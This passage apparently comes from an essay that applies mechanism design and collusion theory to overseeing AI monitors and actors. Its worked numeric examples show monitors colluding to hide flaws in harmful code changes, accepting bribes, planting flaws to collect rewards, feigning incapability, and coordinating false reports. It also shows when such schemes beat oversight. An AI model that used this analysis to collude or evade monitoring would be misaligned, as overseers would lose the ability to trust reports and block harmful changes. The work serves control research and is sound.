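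To see why, suppose the overseer can approve a change, block it or return it for revision, and the monitors rank these outcomes in a cycle.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | Approve | Block | Revise |
| Monitor 2 | Block | Revise | Approve |
| Monitor 3 | Revise | Approve | Block |

Suppose the mechanism has a strong equilibrium that leads to approval. Monitors 2 and 3 both prefer revision, so monitor 1's equilibrium message must prevent revision whatever the other two do. Now suppose that monitors 2 and 3 rank revision first and monitor 1 ranks it last. The no-veto-power condition requires revision, but monitor 1 can prevent it by sending that same message, and will. If the equilibrium in the cycle leads to one of the other outcomes, a different monitor has a veto by the same argument.

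The problem disappears when there are only two outcomes. Maskin shows that a majority vote among three participants then implements the majority's preference in strong equilibrium. This doesn't help the overseer much if two of the three monitors want everything approved.

Another of Maskin's rules suits the code change better. Everyone names an outcome. If they all name the same one, it takes effect, and otherwise the status quo stays. In strong equilibrium, this rule selects exactly the outcomes that nobody ranks below the status quo and that the group could not unanimously improve on. If preferences are unrestricted, this is the only implementable target that protects everyone from doing worse than the status quo.

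Suppose again that two monitors want every change approved and one conscientious monitor wants only harmful changes blocked. The status quo is to block a change, and the overseer approves it only if all three monitors say "approve".

- If the change is harmful, the conscientious monitor says "block". The other two can do nothing about it, even together.
- If the change is safe, all three want approval. They may start from a consensus on "block", which no monitor can change alone, but they can abandon it together and all be better off.

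The rule therefore achieves the target in every strong equilibrium, without an integer game and without the overseer knowing which monitor is conscientious. The monitors' ability to coordinate helps the overseer here, because without it the three monitors may remain stuck blocking safe changes. For that reason, the rule doesn't fully implement the target in Nash equilibrium.

But strong equilibrium assumes that the monitors cannot pay each other. If they can, and the two others each gain 100 units from approval, they can offer the conscientious monitor up to 200 units for its consent. Its preference for blocking harmful changes then has to be worth more to it than everything the others can offer, whereas under Maskin's original mechanism even a very weak preference was enough.

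According to Maskin and Sjostrom, Dutta and Sen found in 1991 a necessary and sufficient condition for implementing general targets in strong equilibrium. The results are more encouraging in exchange economies, where participants divide up a stock of goods. A mechanism there can implement any monotonic and efficient target that gives everyone something, in Nash and strong equilibrium at once, even if members of a group can trade goods among themselves afterwards. However, an outcome counts as efficient if no alternative would make all the participants better off, so the preferences of an overseer who is not a participant are ignored.

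### Slightly honest coalitions

With simultaneous reports, one monitor with a very slight preference for honesty was enough to remove the need for monotonicity. Savva (2018), in *Strong implementation with partially honest individuals*, asks how much of this survives when groups can deviate. In that paper every participant is slightly honest, and the designer knows it. Savva proves that with three or more participants, a mechanism can then implement any target that satisfies three conditions:

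- The target never selects an outcome if everyone strictly prefers some other one.
- Some outcome is worse for everyone, in every state, than anything the target selects, so the designer can use it as a punishment.
- If nobody ranks outcome b below a selected outcome a, and at least one participant is indifferent between them, the target selects b as well.

Monotonicity isn't one of the listed conditions. Savva's mechanism lets participants raise a flag when they object. If all of them name the same false state, any one of them can raise a flag, name the true state and propose the outcome the others have agreed on. The outcome stays the same, and a slightly honest participant prefers to reach it by telling the truth. The mechanism can therefore implement the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains between bargainers, which ordinary Nash implementation can't reach. It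 also contains an integer game, so the usual objection to those games applies.

Savva proves that the first condition is also necessary if the mechanism can produce every outcome. In the code change example, if all three monitors gain from every approval, they all prefer approval to a block at the same rewards. A rule that blocks harmful changes at those rewards therefore violates the condition, however many of the monitors are slightly honest. Under Nash equilibrium, a fixed pool of rewards and one slightly honest monitor could block harmful changes even in this case, but that result no longer holds once the monitors can deviate together.

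### What a pair can gain together

The overseer can test other mechanisms by adding up the payoffs of a possible coalition's members. If members can pay each other, they will choose whatever gives the largest total and divide it so that everyone gains. The comparison below is not from the literature but follows from the payoffs in three mechanisms: the staged sale of a good worth 14 to the buyer, a debate with a reward R for the winner, and Bergemann and colleagues' peer scoring of types H and L.

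| Mechanism | Pair's total if honest | Pair's total if it agrees to lie | What one member gains by breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sale | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Debate | R | R | R |
| Peer scoring | 4/3 | 14/9 | 2/9 |

In the staged sale, an honest buyer pays 14 for something worth 14 to him, so the seller gets 14 and he gains nothing. If he reports "low" and she doesn't challenge him, she gets 10 and he gains 4. The lie shifts 4 from her to him but doesn't increase their total, so they have no joint gain from colluding. A small outside stake can give them one. If the pair owed a 10% tax on the recorded price, they would pay 1.4 after an honest report and 1 after the lie. Lying would leave them 0.4 better off together, and the buyer could compensate the seller in cash.

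The version with an actor and a monitor already includes an outside stake, since the actor gains 14 units if a harmful change is approved.

Debaters whose rewards always sum to a fixed total R also gain nothing from colluding if they care only about those rewards. But if each gains one more unit when the overseer approves the change, the monitor can agree to lose deliberately, and the pair gets R + 2 instead of R. Raising R increases what the monitor could gain by breaking the agreement, but if the agreement is binding, the pair gains two units from it however large R is.

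Peer scoring rewards collusion even when the agents have no outside stake. Honest agents average 2/3 each, but if both always report H, each scores 7/9 every time. In the code example, both monitors always report that they found nothing, and the overseer approves every change. The monitors gain from this only when a change is harmful. When one monitor has found a flaw, the pair scores 1 + 1/9 in total by reporting honestly and 14/9 by hiding the flaw.

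Such an agreement has to be binding, because an agent that expects its partner to report H can report L and score 1 instead of 7/9. No other equilibrium of the scoring game gives both agents more than 2/3 on average, so honesty is coalition-proof here, although it isn't a strong equilibrium.

The overseer multiplies all the scores by Λ. When agents have strong individual reasons to lie, it needs a large Λ to make lying alone unprofitable, but a larger Λ also increases the gain from collusion. With Λ = 900, the pair gains an average of 200 units per code change by always reporting H.

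The overseer could remove this gain by paying each agent an extra 4/9 whenever the other agent reports L. An agent's own report doesn't affect its bonus, so its individual incentives stay the same. The pair now gets 14/9 whether both report H or only one does. But this only puts peer scoring in the same position as debate. If both monitors gain anything from approvals, they again do better by hiding flaws.

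### Why the total has to depend on the truth

Rearranging the rewards cannot solve this problem by itself. Suppose every AI that knows the state belongs to the coalition. For each set of messages, the members receive some total reward from the overseer, plus whatever they gain from the resulting decision. If neither amount depends on whether the change is safe, the same messages give the largest total in both states. The coalition then acts like a single monitor without a preference reversal, and no mechanism can make such a monitor reveal the state.

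The overseer therefore has to make the coalition's total depend on the truth. It can do so with an occasional investigation. Let G be the coalition's joint gain from a false report, q the probability that the overseer investigates and discovers the truth, and P the total penalty for the members if it finds a lie. Lying then gains the coalition G − qP, so honesty is at least as good if

qP ≥ G.

If the coalition gains 5 units and the overseer investigates 2% of reports, the penalty has to be at least 250.

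G has to include the gains of everyone who benefits from the collusion. If an actor gains 1,000 units from approval and the monitors gain nothing, the actor can still pay the monitors to collude. An overseer that counted only the monitors' gains would therefore set the penalty far too low. The coalition must also be unable to predict which reports the overseer will investigate, and the investigators must not belong to it.

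Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same reasoning to one AI acting alone. They build on Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* may check the answers. The solver gains Ω from a misleading answer, such as a confident guess, but its reward falls from r_A to r_M if the auditor catches it. Good behaviour pays if

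p_audit × (r_A − r_M) ≥ Ω.

This is the inequality above for a coalition of one. But here the auditor is an AI that also responds to rewards. It gets r_catch for finding a bad answer, pays r_fp for a false alarm, and pays r_audit for every check. In the only equilibrium, when rewards are fixed and in the normal range, both AIs randomise:

- The auditor checks a share Ω / (r_A − r_M) of the answers.
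- The solver behaves well on a share (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) of the questions.

Suppose Ω = 5, the penalty is 250, and the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 2 for a false alarm and loses 1 per check. The auditor then checks 2% of answers, and the solver misbehaves on 25% of questions. If the overseer raises the penalty to 2,500, the auditor checks only 0.2% of answers, and the solver still misbehaves on 25% of questions. The solver's behaviour depends on the *auditor's* rewards, because the auditor stops checking once bad answers become rare enough.

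Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting the rewards throughout training. In a programming task with a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baseline. An overseer that relies on qP ≥ G can do something simpler and choose the investigations itself at random, so that q doesn't depend on whether a monitor finds it worthwhile to investigate.

### Paying more than the largest bribe

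A severe penalty also gives an AI more reason to bribe whoever might expose it. If the solver loses 250 when caught, it would pay the auditor up to 250 not to expose it. Agarwal and colleagues cite Becker and George Stigler's proposal to pay enforcers enough to make collusion irrational. In this example, the auditor would need to gain at least 250 from a catch after paying for the check, far more than the 10 units above.

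Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, developed this idea into a theory of organisations with three levels, which he published as an article in 1986. He argued that coalitions can greatly reduce both the effort of supervisors and communication within a hierarchy. The model works as follows:

1. An owner employs a worker without knowing how productive the worker is. A supervisor sometimes obtains proof of this, which the supervisor can hide but not fake.
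2. A productive worker earns extra if the owner remains ignorant, because the worker can then meet an ordinary target with little effort. Proof of high productivity would end this.
3. The worker is therefore willing to pay the supervisor up to the value of these extra earnings to hide the proof.
4. The owner promises the supervisor at least as much for presenting it. The worker can no longer afford the supervisor's silence.

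Tirole also showed that the owner can do as well with a contract that prevents bribes as with one that allows them. Economists call this the *collusion-proofness principle*. It means the designer only has to compare mechanisms under which no side contract is worthwhile, just as the revelation principle lets the designer consider only mechanisms under which no one gains by lying.

In the code example, the proof could be a test that the harmful change fails. If approval of the change is worth 14 to the actor, the overseer has to give the monitor a reward of at least 14 for producing the test. If bribes lose half their value when transferred, perhaps because the AIs can only exchange awkward favours, a reward of 7 is enough.

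This reward has a further cost when the supervisor is human, because finding proof is partly luck and people who dislike risk want compensation for uncertain pay. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes Tirole's best contract as a compromise between preventing collusion and insuring the supervisor against that uncertainty. An overseer that can raise an AI's training reward for free avoids much of this cost.

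The monitor might also accept a bribe to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model. In the code example, suppose looking costs the monitor c and finds the flaw in a harmful change with probability p. If the monitor agrees not to look, the pair saves c and avoids a p chance of losing 14. So the reward w for producing proof has to satisfy

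w ≥ 14 + c/p.

If monitoring costs 1 and has a 90% chance of finding the flaw, w must be about 15.1, barely more than before. If the chance is 10%, w must be 24. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's finding that a designer can ignore payments for not monitoring when supervision is cheap and likely to succeed. The difference matters for AIs because an overseer can't easily tell a monitor that chose not to look from one that looked and missed the flaw.

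### When the actor can create the evidence

Unlike Tirole's worker, who doesn't choose how productive to be, an actor often chooses what code to write. If it can make an agreement with the monitor before writing the code, the reward for proof gives the pair a reason to produce harmful code. In the earlier example, a safe change is worth 10 to the actor and a harmful one is worth 14. An honest pair gets 10, but the actor could deliberately submit a harmful change, let the monitor expose it, and share the monitor's reward of at least 14.

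The overseer can't fix this by also fining the actor for each harmful change that the monitor exposes. A fine of 50 would raise the largest bribe from 14 to 64, so the monitor's reward would also have to rise to 64. The pair would still get 14 (64 minus 50) by planting a flaw and reporting it. To prevent bribes, any combination of fines and rewards must give the pair at least 14 for exposing a harmful change, because they get 14 by hiding it.

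Random investigations solve this problem by making hidden flaws less valuable. Suppose the overseer investigates 2% of approved changes after their release and takes 250 from the pair for each concealed flaw it finds. The expected penalty is 5, so hiding a harmful change is worth 14 − 5 = 9 to the pair. A reward between 9 and 10 for proof, with no fine, makes reporting a flaw better than hiding it but worse than submitting a safe change.

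### What the members don't know about each other

The actor and monitor in these examples know exactly what an agreement is worth to each of them. In 1997 Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied coalitions whose members have secrets from one another. In their model, a third party with no information of its own offers the members a side contract that specifies what each should report to the designer and who should pay whom. Each member must prefer this contract to playing the mechanism without an agreement, and must have a reason to be honest with the third party.

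A coalition therefore has its own mechanism design problem. The actor may not know how large a bribe the monitor needs, and the monitor has a reason to exaggerate. In Myerson's example of a buyer and a seller, secrets of this kind prevented some worthwhile trades even under the best plan. An agreement to deceive the overseer can fail for the same reason, which helps the overseer.

Laffont and Martimort found that when the members' private information is independent, collusion need not leave the designer worse off. Collusion does harm the designer who has to offer all participants the same terms, because this restriction removes some ways to divide them. An overseer of AIs usually has no such restriction and can give each monitor a different reward scale or ask each one a different question.

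In 2000 they studied correlated information, which peer scoring depends on. Even slight correlation lets the designer reach its ideal outcome when there is no collusion, but they found that under collusion it helps only slightly, and that the designer gets close to its ideal only when the correlation is almost perfect. A likely reason is that the peer-scoring formula needs an enormous Λ when types have nearly the same beliefs, so a coalition can gain enormous amounts by coordinating its reports.

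### When collusion costs the designer nothing

Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim (2006) showed that a designer can often make a mechanism collusion-proof without any loss. Their basic idea resembles the sale of a business to its managers for a fixed price:

1. Start with the mechanism that would be best for the designer if nobody colluded, and calculate the designer's average payoff.
2. Change the payments so that the designer gets this same payoff whatever the participants report. Each participant's own expected payment stays the same, so individual honesty is still worthwhile.
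3. The coalition now bears the full cost of any misreport. It can rearrange its reports as it likes, but it can't gain at the designer's expense.

Because the designer's payoff is fixed, it doesn't matter how the members bargain or who is in charge. The result covers independent information and many kinds of correlated information, but not the simple two-participant case in which Laffont and Martimort found that collusion lowers the designer's payoff. It also covers coalitions of only some participants, as long as the mechanism protects the others from losing when the coalition lies.

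In *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation*, Safronov (2018) uses a related method in which each pair of participants compensate each other directly for the effects of their reports. Under certain conditions, anyone who reports truthfully gets a guaranteed payoff whatever the others report. So if everyone outside a group is honest, the group gets the rest of the total payoff and can't increase that amount by lying.

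These results depend on conditions that AI monitors satisfy only in part.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI monitors? |
|---|---|
| Members have secrets from one another | Only if the overseer separates them |
| Members value rewards at a constant rate | Plausible for rewards in training, doubtful for promises in a prompt |
| The designer can move rewards freely between members | Yes, if rewards cost nothing |
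| Members can't agree in advance to refuse to take part | Uncertain, because AIs can pretend to be incapable |
| Payments can make up for the designer's losses | No |

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that AI agents naturally have private information. Each agent sees only what fits in its own context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and may not reveal its reasoning. The overseer can give monitors more private information by showing them different files or instructions. But the three monitors in the code example all know whether the change is safe. If they are copies of one model, they probably also know what the others want, which leaves them little private information to make bargaining difficult. The same is true of nearly identical monitors that can show each other their contexts.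 Laffont and Martimort's encouraging result for almost perfect correlation doesn't cover these monitors, because it assumes that coalition members still have private information.

The ability to refuse is a problem because Che and Kim's participants form a coalition only after each has accepted the mechanism. The monitors can't refuse to take part, since the overseer decides whether to run an AI. But all three monitors could answer "I cannot tell" about every change, which has much the same effect as refusing.

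The last row of the table shows the most serious difficulty. A fixed payment protects a designer who cares about money, but an overseer who approves a back door suffers a loss that no change to an AI's reward can make up for. The overseer could try to penalize the monitors by the amount of that loss. But the loss depends on whether the change is harmful, which the overseer doesn't know, so the overseer would have to find out in at least some cases. This leads back to random investigations and the condition qP ≥ G.

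Safronov's method has a similar limit because it implements the outcome with the highest total payoff for the participants. If three monitors each gain 100 units from a harmful change and nobody charges them for the damage, the outcome it implements is approval of the change.

### When only some of the monitors collude

An overseer may be able to assume that at most k of its n monitors collude, perhaps because they come from different developers. In 2002 Kfir Eliaz introduced *fault-tolerant implementation* for mechanisms with a few faulty participants. Neither the designer nor the other participants know who the faulty ones are or what they will do. In a *fault-tolerant equilibrium*, each reliable participant's strategy is best no matter what up to k faulty participants do, even if they act together. The mechanism must also produce the right outcome despite their behaviour.

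Eliaz's main result covers cases where k < n/2 − 1. With k = 0, this gives the familiar minimum of three participants. The overseer needs five to tolerate one faulty monitor and seven to tolerate two.

Three monitors are too few to tolerate a faulty one, even though a majority vote would still be right if the other two were honest. If the faulty monitor lies, either of the other two can decide the result by telling the same lie, so each may have a reason to do so. To remove that reason, the overseer must be able to disregard k faulty monitors and one more that tries to exploit them. The remaining n − k − 1 monitors must therefore outnumber these k + 1, which gives Eliaz's condition.

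The target must also satisfy no veto power and a stronger form of monotonicity. Ordinary monotonicity can hold when only one participant's ranking reverses as the state changes, but that participant might be the faulty one. An overseer that relied on one conscientious monitor would therefore need others whose preferences also depend on whether the change is harmful.

Something other than the reward scheme has to keep the number of faulty participants at or below k. Eliaz divides participants into faulty and reliable ones in advance, but a coalition with something to offer can recruit new members. If each of five monitors would join for 50 units, and the coalition gains 300 from a harmful change, it can pay all five a total of 250 and still profit.

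*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies decisions that agents make in sequence and counts how many of them could have prevented a harmful outcome. An agent is *responsible* for harm if, at some point before it occurred, they had a strategy that would have avoided it whatever everyone else did. A procedure has *peer k-oversight* if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With (k + 1)-oversight, a coalition of k agents can't cause harm unless at least one agent outside the coalition could have prevented it and didn't.

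In their example, six factories stand around three lakes and release their waste in a fixed order. Each factory can choose between two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories choose it. Three AI agents control the factories. The first agent decides for factories 1 and 4, the second for 2 and 5, and the third for 3 and 6. After the first three factories have acted, there are two possibilities:

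- Each lake has received waste from one factory. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can reach four.
- One lake has received waste from two factories. Its fish die only if both of the remaining factories that can reach it choose it. Different agents control these two factories, so either agent can save the fish alone.

Two agents are therefore responsible whenever fish die, and a single rogue agent can't kill them if the others do what they can to prevent it. In a simpler version with three factories, however, no division of control gives two-oversight.

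Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control achieves k-oversight, then so does some division among just k agents. They also give an algorithm that finds such a division, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the procedure. An overseer could use the algorithm to check a long approval process in which different AIs write, test and release code.

For a single code change, the overseer can get three-oversight by requiring approval from each of three monitors. This is again Maskin's rule, with blocking the change as the status quo. Two colluding monitors can't get a harmful change through if the third uses its veto. Protecting against one rogue monitor requires only two monitors with vetoes, compared with five in Eliaz's result.

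The smaller number is possible because peer oversight covers only one kind of mistake, approving a harmful change. Eliaz's mechanisms must also approve safe changes when some monitors are faulty, whereas a single rogue monitor with a veto can block every safe change. Peer oversight also concerns only what agents can do, not what they want. A monitor that gains 100 units from approval can be fully responsible for a harmful change, in Mohsen and Naumov's sense, and still have no reason to stop it.

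## Using one biased AI to correct another

An AI's *bias* is the gap between the outcome it wants and the outcome the overseer wants. An overseer that knows how its AIs' biases relate to one another can use one AI to correct another, sometimes without making any payments. This works best when the overseer has to choose an amount, such as how much memory a program may use, because each bias then has a size and a direction.

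### Two advisers who want different things

Suppose the overseer must decide how many gigabytes of memory and how many processors a new program gets. The right amounts are 4 gigabytes and 5 processors, and two monitors know this. Monitor 1 wants the program to get 2 more gigabytes and 1 more processor than that, and monitor 2 wants it to get 1 more gigabyte and 2 more processors. Each monitor's loss is the squared distance between what the program gets and what the monitor wants. The overseer doesn't pay the monitors or commit to a decision rule, a setting economists call *cheap talk*.

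If the overseer asks for the right amounts directly, both monitors have a reason to exaggerate. It can instead ask monitor 1 for memory + 2 × processors, and monitor 2 for 2 × memory + processors. The honest answers are 14 and 13, and the overseer solves the two equations to get 4 for memory and 5 for processors.

Now suppose monitor 2 is honest and monitor 1 adds 3k to its answer. The overseer then allocates 4 − k gigabytes and 5 + 2k processors, and monitor 1's loss is

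(2 + k)² + (1 − 2k)² = 5 + 5k².

This is smallest when k = 0, so monitor 1 does best by telling the truth. A lie can get it more of one resource only by leaving it with less of the other, and the overseer chooses the questions so that this trade is never worthwhile. The weights in each monitor's question are the other monitor's biases.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that with more than one adviser and more than one dimension, full honesty is almost always possible, however large the conflict of interest. Battaglini (1999), the working-paper version, gives the construction used here. With quadratic losses, the only condition is that the two biases don't lie along the same line. The overseer needs to know the direction of each bias but not its size.

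Both monitors would gain from lying together. If each added 4.5 to its answer, the program would get 1.5 too much of both resources, and each monitor's loss would fall from 5 to 0.5. But each monitor does best by exaggerating only 80% as much as the other, so without enforcement, each would keep scaling back until neither exaggerated. Battaglini calls the honest equilibrium "collusion proof" in this sense, but the term doesn't cover binding agreements.

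The monitors must also answer at the same time. If monitor 2 heard monitor 1's answer first, monitor 1 would add 4 to its answer, monitor 2 would respond by adding 3.2 to its own, and the program would get 0.8 gigabytes and 1.6 processors too many. Battaglini shows that monitors answering in turn can still be honest if their two biases are at right angles.

The method fails when the overseer has only one quantity to choose, since all biases then lie along the same line. Honest equilibria can exist in that case, but Battaglini finds that these equilibria don't survive even a small chance of adviser mistakes when biases are large. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) gives a geometric condition for full honesty when the overseer's choices are limited and the overseer is unsure of the biases. In laboratory tests with people,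 Vespa and Wilson (2016) found full honesty in particular settings, but partial information was the norm.

### Competition among advisers

Opposing biases can also help with a plain choice between approving and blocking a code change. In exact form, the condition that Collina and colleagues place on the AIs' utilities is that there are non-negative weights w_i adding up to one, and a constant c, such that

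|Σ_i w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state y. Here U_i is AI i's utility and u is the user's. In equilibrium, the user then does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI.

Suppose two monitors each gain 1 unit from a correct decision about a code change. Monitor 1 also gains 5 from any approval, and monitor 2 gains 5 from any block. Their average utility is the value of a correct decision plus a constant 2.5, so the condition holds exactly. If their utilities depended only on approvals and blocks, the average would be the same whatever the overseer did, and the condition would fail. The monitors' utilities must therefore give some weight to correctness, though it can be much smaller than the weight on their biases.

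Neither monitor has a preference reversal here, because once it has read the change, monitor 1 always wants approval and monitor 2 always wants a block. Collina and colleagues can still guarantee a good result because each AI's developer commits to a way of answering before any particular case arises, for example by releasing a model with fixed weights. If half of all changes are safe, monitor 2's average payoff is 0.5 when the overseer approves everything. It rises to 3.5 if monitor 2's developer releases an honest version, because the overseer will then follow its advice.

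The general proof is short for a user who tests all the AIs and then relies on the best one:

1. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user does worse than with a perfectly aligned AI by more than 2ε.
2. Any developer could then switch to the aligned AI's way of answering, and the user would choose its AI.
3. No developer does so, which means that every one of them likes the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one.
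4. The weighted sum of their utilities is therefore at least as high now as it would be under the aligned outcome. But this sum is within ε of the user's own utility, apart from the constant, so she can't be worse off by more than 2ε.

A decision-maker with varied advisers can still be misled if the advisers' developers ignore one another. In an example by Collina and colleagues, a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. She hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, whose utilities add up to hers. A prosecutor who assumes that nobody else will advise the judge reveals nothing, since she would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who assumes the same describes half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge's expected utility is 5/3, compared with the 2 she would get from always being right.

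Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition on utilities is realistic. They asked a language model to score 1,000 moral scenarios, then to score them again under 100 rephrased versions of the prompt. The best weighted combination of the 100 versions matched the original scores with about 52% less squared error than the best single version. For average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%, although a plain average of the versions did worse than the best single one. Combinations of nine language models also came closer to individual people's survey answers than any single model did.

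These results show smaller average errors, but the theorem as stated needs a bound on the largest error. Rephrased prompts are also a favourable case, because their errors partly cancel. If each AI's utility were correct on average and had independent errors, Collina and colleagues' bound would require 254 AIs to ensure ε ≤ 0.1 with 95% probability, even with only two actions and two states. Adding more AIs would not cancel errors that they all share.

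Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small tables of utilities with up to six AIs. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. These calculations check the theorem numerically but don't show that real developers or models would reach an equilibrium. The theory assumes that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears.

Side payments do no harm if all the weights are equal, because the user's utility is still a weighted sum after a group of AIs pools its gains. If the weights are unequal, the group may favour members whose interests have little weight in that sum.

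A monitor that serves many users can be less helpful. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that a similar guarantee holds for every user if developers can tailor their AIs to each one. If each developer must offer everyone the same AI, users can learn essentially nothing in some equilibria, because a developer may withhold information from everyone to avoid outcomes it dislikes for some users.

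### Rewards that depend on disagreement

The AIs in the models above only give advice, but Bergemann and colleagues also use opposing biases to control AIs that act. Suppose two AIs each set an alarm threshold in a different part of a program. Both AIs know the right threshold θ, which is the same for both parts. AI i chooses the threshold a_i and loses (a_i − θ − b_i)², where b_i is its bias. The overseer knows neither θ nor the biases, and loses (a_1 − θ)² + (a_2 − θ)².

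The overseer knows that the biases lie on a particular curve, b_2 = f(b_1). The function f is continuous and strictly decreasing, with f(0) = 0, so the AIs are biased in opposite directions. The simplest case is b_2 = −b_1. With biases of −0.2 and 0.2, unrewarded AIs would choose θ − 0.2 and θ + 0.2, and the overseer would lose 0.08.

Now suppose the overseer charges each AI 4.5D², where D = a_2 − a_1 is the gap between their thresholds. In the only equilibrium, the AIs choose θ − 0.02 and θ + 0.02, and the overseer loses 0.0008. A larger charge brings both thresholds closer to θ.

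If one bias is always twice as large as the other, equal charges would leave both thresholds too close to what the more biased AI wants. For a general curve, Bergemann and colleagues use the rewards

r_1(D) = 2η ∫₀^(D/η) g(s) ds + D²/2

r_2(D) = −2η ∫₀^(D/η) (g(s) + s) ds + D²/2.

Here g(s) is the value of b_1 for which b_2 − b_1 = s, and η is a positive number that the overseer chooses. The charge of 4.5D² corresponds to η = 0.1. In equilibrium, D/η equals b_2 − b_1, so the gap between the thresholds reveals the gap between the biases, and the curve then gives both biases. The rewards correct for both biases without a separate reporting stage.

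Their Proposition 8 states that the equilibrium is unique for every pair of biases on the curve and every θ. The overseer's loss is

(η²/2)(b_2 − b_1)²,

which it can make as small as it likes by choosing a small η. Unlike the peer scoring in the same paper, this mechanism has no bad equilibria.

But these results depend on the overseer knowing the curve on which the two biases lie. If the overseer assumes that b_2 = −b_1 when both biases are really 0.2, the AIs agree on θ + 0.2 and incur no charge, and the overseer still loses 0.08. Under the charge of 4.5D², the average error always equals the average bias, whatever η is. Two AIs with similar training may well be biased in the same direction. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how best to link rewards when the biases don't lie on a curve.

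Side payments have a similar effect. A pair that maximises its total payoff chooses thresholds whose average error equals its average bias, because rewards based only on D can't influence the average. With biases of −0.1 and 0.2 and η = 0.1, the average error would be 0.05, whereas without side payments the two thresholds would be off by 0.015 in opposite directions.

### How much power to give a biased monitor

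Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak monitor that oversees a strong actor. The right threshold θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the actor learns it. The monitor doesn't, but it can see the actor's bias b, perhaps by reading the actor's reasoning. The monitor has a bias of its own, w, and its loss is (a − θ − w)². The overseer can give it one of three powers:

- **Approval.** The monitor either lets the actor choose freely or imposes a threshold of 0.5.
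- **Permissions.** The monitor decides which thresholds the actor may choose, for example by setting a maximum.
- **Rewards.** The monitor sets the actor's reward for each threshold.

Each power includes the ones before it, so the monitor never does worse with more power. The same is not true of the overseer. Proposition 9 gives its expected loss, with d = b − w:

| Monitor's power | Overseer's expected loss |
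|---|---|
| Approval | b² if d² ≤ 1/12 + w², otherwise 1/12 |
| Permissions | d² − (4/3)\|d\|³ + 2wd(1 − 2\|d\|) + w² if \|d\| < 1/2, otherwise 1/12 + w² |
| Rewards | w² |

In their example, the actor's bias is either 0.3 or zero. With a monitor bias of 0.1, the formulas give:

| Monitor's power | Loss if the actor's bias is 0.3 | Loss if the actor has no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.090 | 0 |
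| Permissions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards always makes the actor choose the monitor's own preferred threshold, θ + 0.1. This is a large improvement if the actor's bias is 0.3, but it gives an unbiased actor a bias of 0.1. A monitor with only the power of approval would let the unbiased actor choose the right threshold. It would also approve the actor with a bias of 0.3, even though the overseer would lose slightly less, 0.083, from a fixed threshold of 0.5.

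The best choice therefore depends on how likely the actor is to be biased and on how biased the monitor is. With these numbers, approval is best if the actor's probability of bias is below about 9%, permissions are best between about 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above about 12%. If that probability is fixed at 5% and the monitor's bias varies, rewards are best up to a bias of about 0.06, permissions from there to about 0.08, and approval above about 0.08.

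### A menu that makes the monitor honest

The overseer can do better by letting the monitor choose only from a prepared menu of reward schedules, one for each bias b̂ that the actor might have. The monitor's choice then amounts to a report of the actor's bias. In Proposition 10, the schedule for b̂ has three parts:

- Any threshold a between 0 and 1 earns −2b̂a. This exactly corrects a bias of b̂, so an actor whose true bias is b acts as if its bias were b − b̂.
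- Two extreme thresholds, A and 1 − A, earn (A − 1)² − 2Ab̂ and (A − 1)² − 2(1 − A)b̂. Both are far outside the range of right answers.
- Every other threshold earns minus infinity.

If the monitor reports the actor's bias truthfully, the actor chooses θ. A monitor that wants higher thresholds would like to understate the bias, so that some of it remains uncorrected. But the actor then prefers the extreme threshold A whenever θ + b − b̂ is above 1, and A is much too high even for the monitor. The extreme threshold at the other end deters overstatement in the same way.

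Suppose A = 1.8, the actor has a bias of 0.3, and the right threshold is 0.95. If the monitor reports 0.2, the actor's payoff is −0.46 from choosing 1 and −0.38 from choosing 1.8, so it chooses the extreme option, 1.8. If the monitor reports 0.3, the actor's payoff is −0.66 from choosing 0.95 and −0.74 from choosing 1.8, so it makes the right choice, 0.95.

The overseer doesn't have to know the monitor's bias, only a limit W on its size. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is the monitor's uniquely best choice if

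A > 1 + W + √(W² + 2W).

With W = 0.1, A must be above about 1.56. The overseer then loses nothing, however biased the actor is.

Under the menu, though, an honest mistake brings the same punishment as a lie. If the monitor misreads a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, the actor sets the threshold to 1.8 in 10% of cases, and the overseer's expected loss is 0.081. That is almost as bad as a fixed threshold of 0.5, which requires neither a monitor nor an actor.

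### A side contract between the monitor and the actor

Proposition 10 assumes that the monitor and the actor each act alone. The following test is not in the paper but uses its payoffs. The monitor's bias is 0.1, the actor's is 0.3, and A is 1.8. The monitor agrees to report 0.2, and the actor promises to choose θ + 0.1, capped at 1, instead of the extreme threshold.

- **Monitor.** An honest report leads to θ and costs the monitor 0.1² = 0.01. Under the agreement, it gets exactly what it wants whenever θ is below 0.9. Above that, its expected loss is the integral of (0.9 − θ)² from 0.9 to 1, which is about 0.0003. It gains about 0.01.
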